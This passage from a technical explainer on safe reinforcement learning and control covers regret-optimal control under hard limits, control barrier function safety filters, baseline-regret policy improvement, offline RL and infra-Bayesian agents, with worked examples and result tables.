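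With C = 1,000, B = 10 and R = 5, the bound is 1.5 percentage points above the unavoidable risk. If the designers forgot to include the catastrophe, C is 0 and there is no bound. A robot arm with zero regret may swing through the space where a person stands, because the policy that defines J*(θ) may do so too.

In linear control, engineers can bound the ratio of a controller's cost to the clairvoyant controller's cost, instead of the difference. Didier and Zeilinger (2022), in *Generalised Regret Optimal Controller Synthesis for Constrained Systems*, treat both as one problem with different weights on the disturbances. In the two-step random walk from the section on exact solutions, the reaction u₁ = −2w₀/3 minimized the largest regret, but its cost can be up to 3.16 times the clairvoyant controller's. With the weaker reaction u₁ = −w₀/2, the cost is never more than 2.5 times as high. Bounding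 the ratio gives a tighter guarantee than bounding the difference when a good controller would have had a low cost, and a looser one when every controller has a high cost.

### Hard limits on states and actions

Some requirements, such as "the arm must stay on its side of the fence", are easier to state as limits than as rewards. In *Safe Control with Minimal Regret*, Martin, Furieri and colleagues (2022) minimise regret subject to such limits. As in the section on exact solutions, the system is linear with known matrices and runs for a finite number of steps. The states and actions must satisfy linear inequalities for every disturbance sequence in a bounded set W.

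Searching directly for feedback gains is awkward. In a random walk with u₀ = k₀x₀ and u₁ = k₁x₁, the second action responds to the initial state with strength k₁(1 + k₀). Such products make the problem non-convex. System level parametrisation avoids them by treating the responses themselves as the unknowns. It writes x = Φ_x w and u = Φ_u w, where w lists the initial state followed by the disturbances. Some linear controller produces these responses exactly when

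(I − ZA)Φ_x − ZBΦ_u = I

and neither matrix uses future disturbances. Here A and B collect the matrices that multiply the state and the action at each step, and Z shifts a sequence by one step. The condition is linear in the unknowns, and the gains follow afterwards as K = Φ_uΦ_x⁻¹.

Now stack Φ_x and Φ_u into Φ, let C hold the cost weights, and write the clairvoyant controller's cost as wᵀOw. The regret is wᵀ(ΦᵀCΦ − O)w, and its maximum over disturbances of unit energy is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix in brackets. That eigenvalue is at most λ exactly when the block matrix

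[ I, C^{1/2}Φ ; ΦᵀC^{1/2}, λI + O ]

has no negative eigenvalue. This is a standard constraint in a semidefinite program, which then minimises λ.

The limits must hold for infinitely many disturbance sequences, but linear programming duality turns each limit into a finite set of linear constraints. For example, if every disturbance lies between −1 and 1, the worst value of a state is the sum of the absolute values of its responses to the disturbances, and that sum must stay within the limit.

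In the two-step random walk, suppose u₁ = −kw₀. The final state is then (1 − k)w₀ + w₁, which can reach |1 − k| + 1. The largest regret is minimised at k = 2/3, where the final state can reach 1.33. Limiting the final state to 1.2 requires k = 0.8 and raises the largest regret from 1 to 1.08. Limiting it to 1 requires k = 1 and raises the largest regret to 1.45. No controller can meet a lower limit, because the last disturbance arrives after the last action.

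The limits also affect the choice of benchmark. By default, the method compares the controller with a clairvoyant one that is allowed to ignore the limits. Martin and colleagues also allow a benchmark that obeys the limits, but then there may be no single clairvoyant controller that is best for every disturbance, so the designer must choose one by its average or worst-case cost. The reward floor in the pushing example raised the same problem.

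The default version was tested on a small system with three state variables and two inputs over 30 steps. With disturbances between −1 and 1, the states had to stay within ±3 and the inputs within ±2. The controller kept to these limits in all 1,000 random trials, as the theory requires. The table compares three controllers designed to respect the limits, showing how far each one's control cost was above the lowest of the three.

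| Disturbance | H2 | H-infinity | Regret-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian noise | 0 | 21% | 11% |
| Uniform between 0.5 and 1 | 63% | over 100% | 0 |
| Sine wave | 58% | over 100% | 0 |
| Worst case | 18% | 0 | 8% |

The regret-optimal controller also had the lowest cost under the five other disturbance patterns tested. On an unstable version of the system, no safe controller existed until the limits were relaxed to ±10. There, the regret-optimal controller had a 52% higher cost than H2 under Gaussian noise, and its advantage over H-infinity was usually below 20%. The Gaussian tests compare only costs, because about a third of standard normal values fall outside the range the safety guarantee covers.

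Any Φ that satisfies the constraints gives a safe controller, even if the solver stops before it finds the smallest regret. But the method cannot certify a neural policy, which has no fixed response matrices. Unlike the safety guarantee, the regret bound covers all disturbances of a given total energy, including sequences that put all of it into one gust. *A System Level Approach to Regret Optimal Control* (Didier, Sieber and Zeilinger, 2022) lowers the regret bound when engineers know a limit on each gust. The program is approximate in that case, but the true optimum is at least 2/π, or about 64%, of the value it computes.

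### Filtering a proposed action

A safety filter leaves the policy alone and corrects its action just before the motors receive it. Aaron Ames and colleagues introduced the most common version in 2014. It requires dynamics that are affine in the action,

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)a,

and a function h that is at least 0 in safe states. The filter allows only actions for which

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)a) ≥ −κh(x),

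where κ is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which h changes. If the condition always holds, h can shrink at most exponentially, so it never falls below 0 and the system never leaves the safe set. The function h is a control barrier function if every safe state has at least one available action that meets the condition.

In a given state, f, g and h are just numbers, so the condition has the form c · a ≥ d. The filter looks for the allowed action closest to the proposed one:

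minimise ‖a − a_prop‖² subject to c · a ≥ d.

If the proposed action already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the solution is

a = a_prop + c · (d − c · a_prop)/‖c‖².

Motor limits add two linear constraints per motor. For the humanoid with 17 joints, this gives a quadratic program with 17 unknowns and 35 constraints, which a computer can solve in well under a millisecond. Unlike a grid, the program does not grow exponentially with the number of motors.

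For example, a cart moves towards a wall at position 1 and can accelerate or brake at a rate of up to 1. While the cart moves forward, h can be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, h = 1 − x − v²/2. The distance alone is a poor choice, because a fast cart close to the wall can no longer stop in time. At position x = 0.3 and speed v = 1, h is 0.2. With κ = 2, the condition on the acceleration a is −1 − a ≥ −0.4, so the cart must brake at a rate of at least 0.6. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 0.5, the filter applies −0.6 instead.

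The guarantee covers the filtered policy that runs on the machine, and the policy being filtered can be any neural network, even an untrained one. The guarantee holds only if h and the model are right. If the brakes may be weak, the designer has to compute the braking distance for the weakest brakes in the uncertainty set. Real controllers act in discrete steps, so they also need a margin for what happens between decisions.

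A safety filter does not preserve a regret bound. In the pushing example, a filter that keeps the reward above −1 reduces the push to 0.73. If the benchmark also excludes unsafe pushes, this push no longer minimises the largest regret. In a longer task, the nearest safe action may also lead the agent into a corner, for example, where the filter blocks every move the policy selects. Engineers who want both guarantees can train with the filter switched on and measure regret against the best filtered policy.

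The hard part is finding h. There are several ways to do it, and each has trouble in high dimensions:

- Engineers can derive h by hand, as with the cart. This works when the danger depends on a few quantities, such as a distance and a speed.
- Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible safe set on a grid of states. It becomes impractical beyond about five or six state variables, and a humanoid has dozens.
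- Sum-of-squares programming searches for a polynomial h by convex optimisation. It needs polynomial dynamics, and for a degree-4 polynomial in 34 state variables there are already 73,815 coefficients.
- A backup controller avoids an explicit formula. The filter simulates, say, an emergency stop from the next state, and permits an action only if the stop would succeed. The safe set is then only as large as the backup controller is good.
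- A neural network can learn h from sampled states, and scales furthest.

With a learned h, the guarantee holds only if someone verifies the condition at every state. Random tests can show that violations are rare, in the sense of the scenario theorem, but the proof that h never falls below 0 requires the condition to hold along the whole path. If 0.1% of states violate it, a robot that makes 100 decisions a second could encounter a violation about every ten seconds.

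### Doing no worse than the current controller

Many machines already have a trusted controller, so engineers can ask for a new policy that is at least as good in every environment in the uncertainty set. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) minimise the largest baseline regret, with the current controller π_B as the reference policy. Keeping π_B gives a baseline regret of 0, so the largest baseline regret of the minimising policy is at most 0. If the true θ is in the set, that policy cannot be worse than π_B.

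The more common test compares the new policy's worst return with the old policy's best return, even if these occur at different values of θ. In an example from the paper, the new policy earns 1 more than the old one in a well-understood state, and then both enter an uncertain state worth either −10 or 10. The common test rejects the new policy because its worst return is −9 and the old policy's best is 10, although the new policy is better by 1 in both cases. The best policy may have to randomise, as with the hidden handle. In another of the paper's examples, neither of two actions guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them by coin toss guarantees an average improvement of 1/2.

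The theorem assumes that engineers know the rewards and have a limit e(s, a), for each state and action, on the total error in the estimated transition probabilities. They can compute this limit from data, but with 100 states and 10 actions, a limit of 0.1 with 95% confidence requires about 15,800 samples of every state–action pair. The formula used for this calculation gives no finite limit when there is a continuum of actions.

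Petrik and colleagues also bound how far the result can fall short of the true optimum. The shortfall is at most that of the baseline, and at most

2γR_max/(1 − γ)² · (ē* + ē_B),

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value, and ē* and ē_B are the average model errors along the paths of the optimal policy and the baseline. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and average errors of 0.1, the formula gives 3,960, while no two returns can differ by more than 200. In most practical cases, the comparison with the baseline is the only part of the bound that matters.

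The safety guarantee applies to the exact optimum, which is NP-hard to find. The tested algorithm instead assumes that the model makes no errors about the baseline's actions, then solves an ordinary robust problem in polynomial time. The guarantee can fail if this assumption is wrong. For example, suppose the model estimates that the baseline's action reaches the goal with probability 0.5 when the true probability is 0.7, and another action is known to reach it with probability 0.6. The algorithm switches to the second action and does worse than the baseline. The assumption is reasonable if the baseline produced most of the data, because the model then estimates its actions most accurately.

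In two simulations, one of customers on a website and one of a battery used to trade electricity, the algorithm usually improved on the baseline more than the alternatives did. Treating the estimated model as accurate could give a policy much worse than the baseline when data were scarce. The amount of electricity to trade is continuous, but the battery simulation divided it into ten levels.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, bring the same idea to neural networks and continuous actions. Their method, ATAC, learns from a fixed set of recorded data and needs no model of the dynamics. The critic f tries to make the new policy look worse than the recorded behaviour π_B, without contradicting the data. It minimises

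L(π, f) + β · (mean squared Bellman error of f on the data),

where L(π, f) is the average of f(s, π) − f(s, a) over recorded states s and actions a. The Bellman error measures how badly f disagrees with the recorded rewards and next states, and β sets its weight. The actor then maximises L(π, f) against this critic.

Suppose the critic's function class contains the true Q-function of every policy the actor can represent, and the actor can represent π_B. The true Q-function has zero Bellman error, and its L equals (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(π_B)). Since the critic picks the minimum, the actor's L never exceeds this true improvement. L is zero for π = π_B whatever the critic does, so the actor can always reach at least zero. The policy it ends up with is therefore at least as good as π_B for every β ≥ 0. When β = 0, the critic ignores the rewards and the actor just imitates the recorded behaviour.

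With N recorded transitions, the guarantee weakens by terms that shrink like 1/√N and β/N, plus an error from imperfect optimisation. It applies to a random mix of all the policies from the training run, and it assumes that the actor's average regret vanishes against any sequence of critics. Cheng and colleagues tested a version that keeps a single policy and uses the standard optimiser Adam, which isn't proven to meet this assumption for neural networks. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the trained robot, although the theorem explains the design.

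The table shows some of their results on simulated robots with continuous actions, as medians over 10 training runs. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance. The last column shows a version of the method that maximises a pessimistic estimate of the return itself, as maximin would, rather than of the improvement over π_B.

| Data | Recorded behaviour | ATAC | Pessimistic return |
|---|---|---|---|
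| Walker, medium quality | 62.0 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium and expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
| Robot hand with pen, human data | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 |
| Robot hand moving a ball, human data | 86.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On one Hopper dataset, ATAC improved on the recorded behaviour for values of β from 0.01 to 10, whereas the other version did so only in a narrow band. The wider range would help engineers who cannot test many settings on a real machine. But on all eight datasets that came from people, or from policies trained to copy them, ATAC did worse than the recorded behaviour, even with the best β and the best saved policy. None of the other methods compared did better than the recorded behaviour there either. One possible reason is that people's actions depend on things outside the recorded state, so no policy in the actor's class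 can reproduce them. The researchers also chose β by testing policies in the simulator, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. In 2023, Mohak Bhardwaj and colleagues extended the approach to learned models of the environment and to baselines other than the recorded behaviour.

### Return bounds from recorded transitions

Engineers can sometimes get an absolute lower bound on the return from the data alone. In *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics, continuous states, a finite list of actions and known Lipschitz constants. These constants, L_f for the next state and L_ρ for the reward, limit how fast each can change with the current state.

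Suppose the agent plans to take the actions a₀, …, a_{T−1}. For each step t, pick a recorded transition that used the same action, went from x_t to y_t, and earned r_t. These transitions come from different episodes, so each usually starts some distance from where the previous one ended. With y₋₁ as the agent's initial state, the return is at least

Σ_t [ r_t − L_{T−t} · ‖y_{t−1} − x_t‖ ], where L_N = L_ρ(1 + L_f + … + L_f^{N−1}).

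Each gap thus lowers the bound by the most that it could change the rewards still to come. With three steps, L_f = L_ρ = 1, and a reward of 1 and a gap of 0.1 at each step, the bound is 3 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 2.4. The algorithm finds the chain of transitions with the highest bound by solving a shortest-path problem. Its running time grows linearly with the number of steps and quadratically with the number of transitions.

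Fonteneau and colleagues tested the cautious method on a robot that had to reach a goal beyond a puddle with very negative rewards. With complete data, both this method and a standard one that generalises from nearby data steered the robot round the puddle. When the researchers deleted all transitions with very negative rewards, the standard method steered the robot straight through the puddle, while the cautious method still steered it round because no data showed that the area was safe.

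The guarantee holds for the computed plan, not only for an ideal one, and the method uses no neural network. But the plan is a fixed sequence of actions that does not change when something unexpected happens. The bound can also be very loose: if L_f = 1.5 and the task has 20 steps, a gap of 0.01 at the first step lowers it by about 66. The guarantee fails if the assumed Lipschitz constants are too low.

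The theorem covers only actions that appear in the data. It extends to continuous actions if the reward and next state are also Lipschitz in the action, but the bound then includes an extra penalty for the distance between the planned and the recorded action. The highest bound always comes from a plan that repeats recorded actions exactly, because any deviation from them adds a penalty. For the arm whose records stop at a torque of 0.6, such a plan would avoid the slipping gears but never discover a better torque of 0.65.

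### When the real environment is outside the set

All these guarantees assume that the uncertainty set contains the real environment. If it doesn't, the loss may grow slowly or suddenly. The arm's regret is at most 0.77 for any box in the set, but 3.3 for a box outside it that needs a torque of 0.75.

For linear systems, Didier and colleagues bound regret by a fixed constant times the energy of the disturbances that actually occur, so the bound holds even if the disturbances were guessed wrong. Disturbances twice as strong as expected raise it fourfold. Guarantees on hard limits do depend on guessing correctly. A controller that keeps the random walk within 1.2 for disturbances up to 1 can let it reach 1.8 if they go up to 1.5.

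Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, is meant to handle environments too complex for the agent to describe. Its hypotheses can be partial. One might be that a lever pays out between 40% and 80% of the time, however the exact rate is set, even by an opponent. The agent maximises its worst-case expected return over all environments that fit the hypothesis. After an observation, it keeps track of the value it would have received in the cases now ruled out. This prevents the kind of conflict that made the agent with static CVaR abandon its plan.

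In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no states. With a single precise hypothesis, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four simple problems, as it should.

In the second test, one lever paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second lever, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per step. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme case, some of which chose the first lever. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform belief would also have chosen the second. Always pulling the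 second lever does not minimise the largest regret, because it has a regret of up to 0.3 per step, while randomly choosing it 62.5% of the time reduces this to about 0.19.

A third test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller prize behind. The environment depends on the agent's policy as well as its action, as it does when poachers learn the rangers' habits. The agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew that accuracy and all the payoffs in advance.

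The last test is the most relevant to safety. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In risky worlds, the better lever also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The table compares its results with those of Bayesian agents that always choose the lever with the higher expected reward.

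| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct belief | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, believes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct belief | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the damage from a badly wrong belief, but its median regret was about 100 times as high when nearly all worlds were safe. A regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse lever. The agent could have learned that the better lever was harmless only by pulling it, which it hardly did, much like a cautious controller in the turn-off phenomenon. The regret figures imply that the worse lever loses 0.4 per pull in a safe world, while the trapped lever loses 9.6 in a risky one. Always choosing the worse lever therefore gives lower average regret when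 more than 4% of worlds are risky.

In all of these tests, the agent's hypotheses included the true environment. They covered risky worlds, and only the Bayesian agent's probabilities were wrong. In a third kind of world, outside these hypotheses, the trap would be on the worse lever and both agents would have triggered it. The researchers leave continuous states, large sets of hypotheses and neural networks to future work.

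### Does a wider set make caution useless?

A set that is too small can be made bigger, but critics object that a cautious agent then does nothing useful, and the pushing example supports them. If θ can lie anywhere in [−3, 3] instead of [−1, 3], the minimax regret push is 0, the same as under maximin. The guarantee also weakens, because the largest regret, which is the square of the set's width divided by 8, rises from 2 to 4.5.

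Under hard limits, widening the set of disturbances eventually leaves no solution. In the random walk with a limit of 1.2, no controller works once the last disturbance can exceed 1.2. The solver reports this failure, whereas an agent that stands still may appear to work properly. When there is no solution, engineers have to either relax the limit, as Martin and colleagues did for their unstable system, or exclude the larger disturbances from the set.

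The objection is weaker against methods that compare a policy with a trusted controller. Suppose the current controller always applies a push of 0.5. If the engineers know that θ is between 1 and 3, minimising the largest baseline regret raises the push to 1, with a guaranteed gain of 0.125. If they widen the set to [−1, 3] or further, no change is sure to help, so the push stays at 0.5. The engineers lose the improvement but keep the performance they already had. This protection requires a trusted controller, which a new type of machine does not have.
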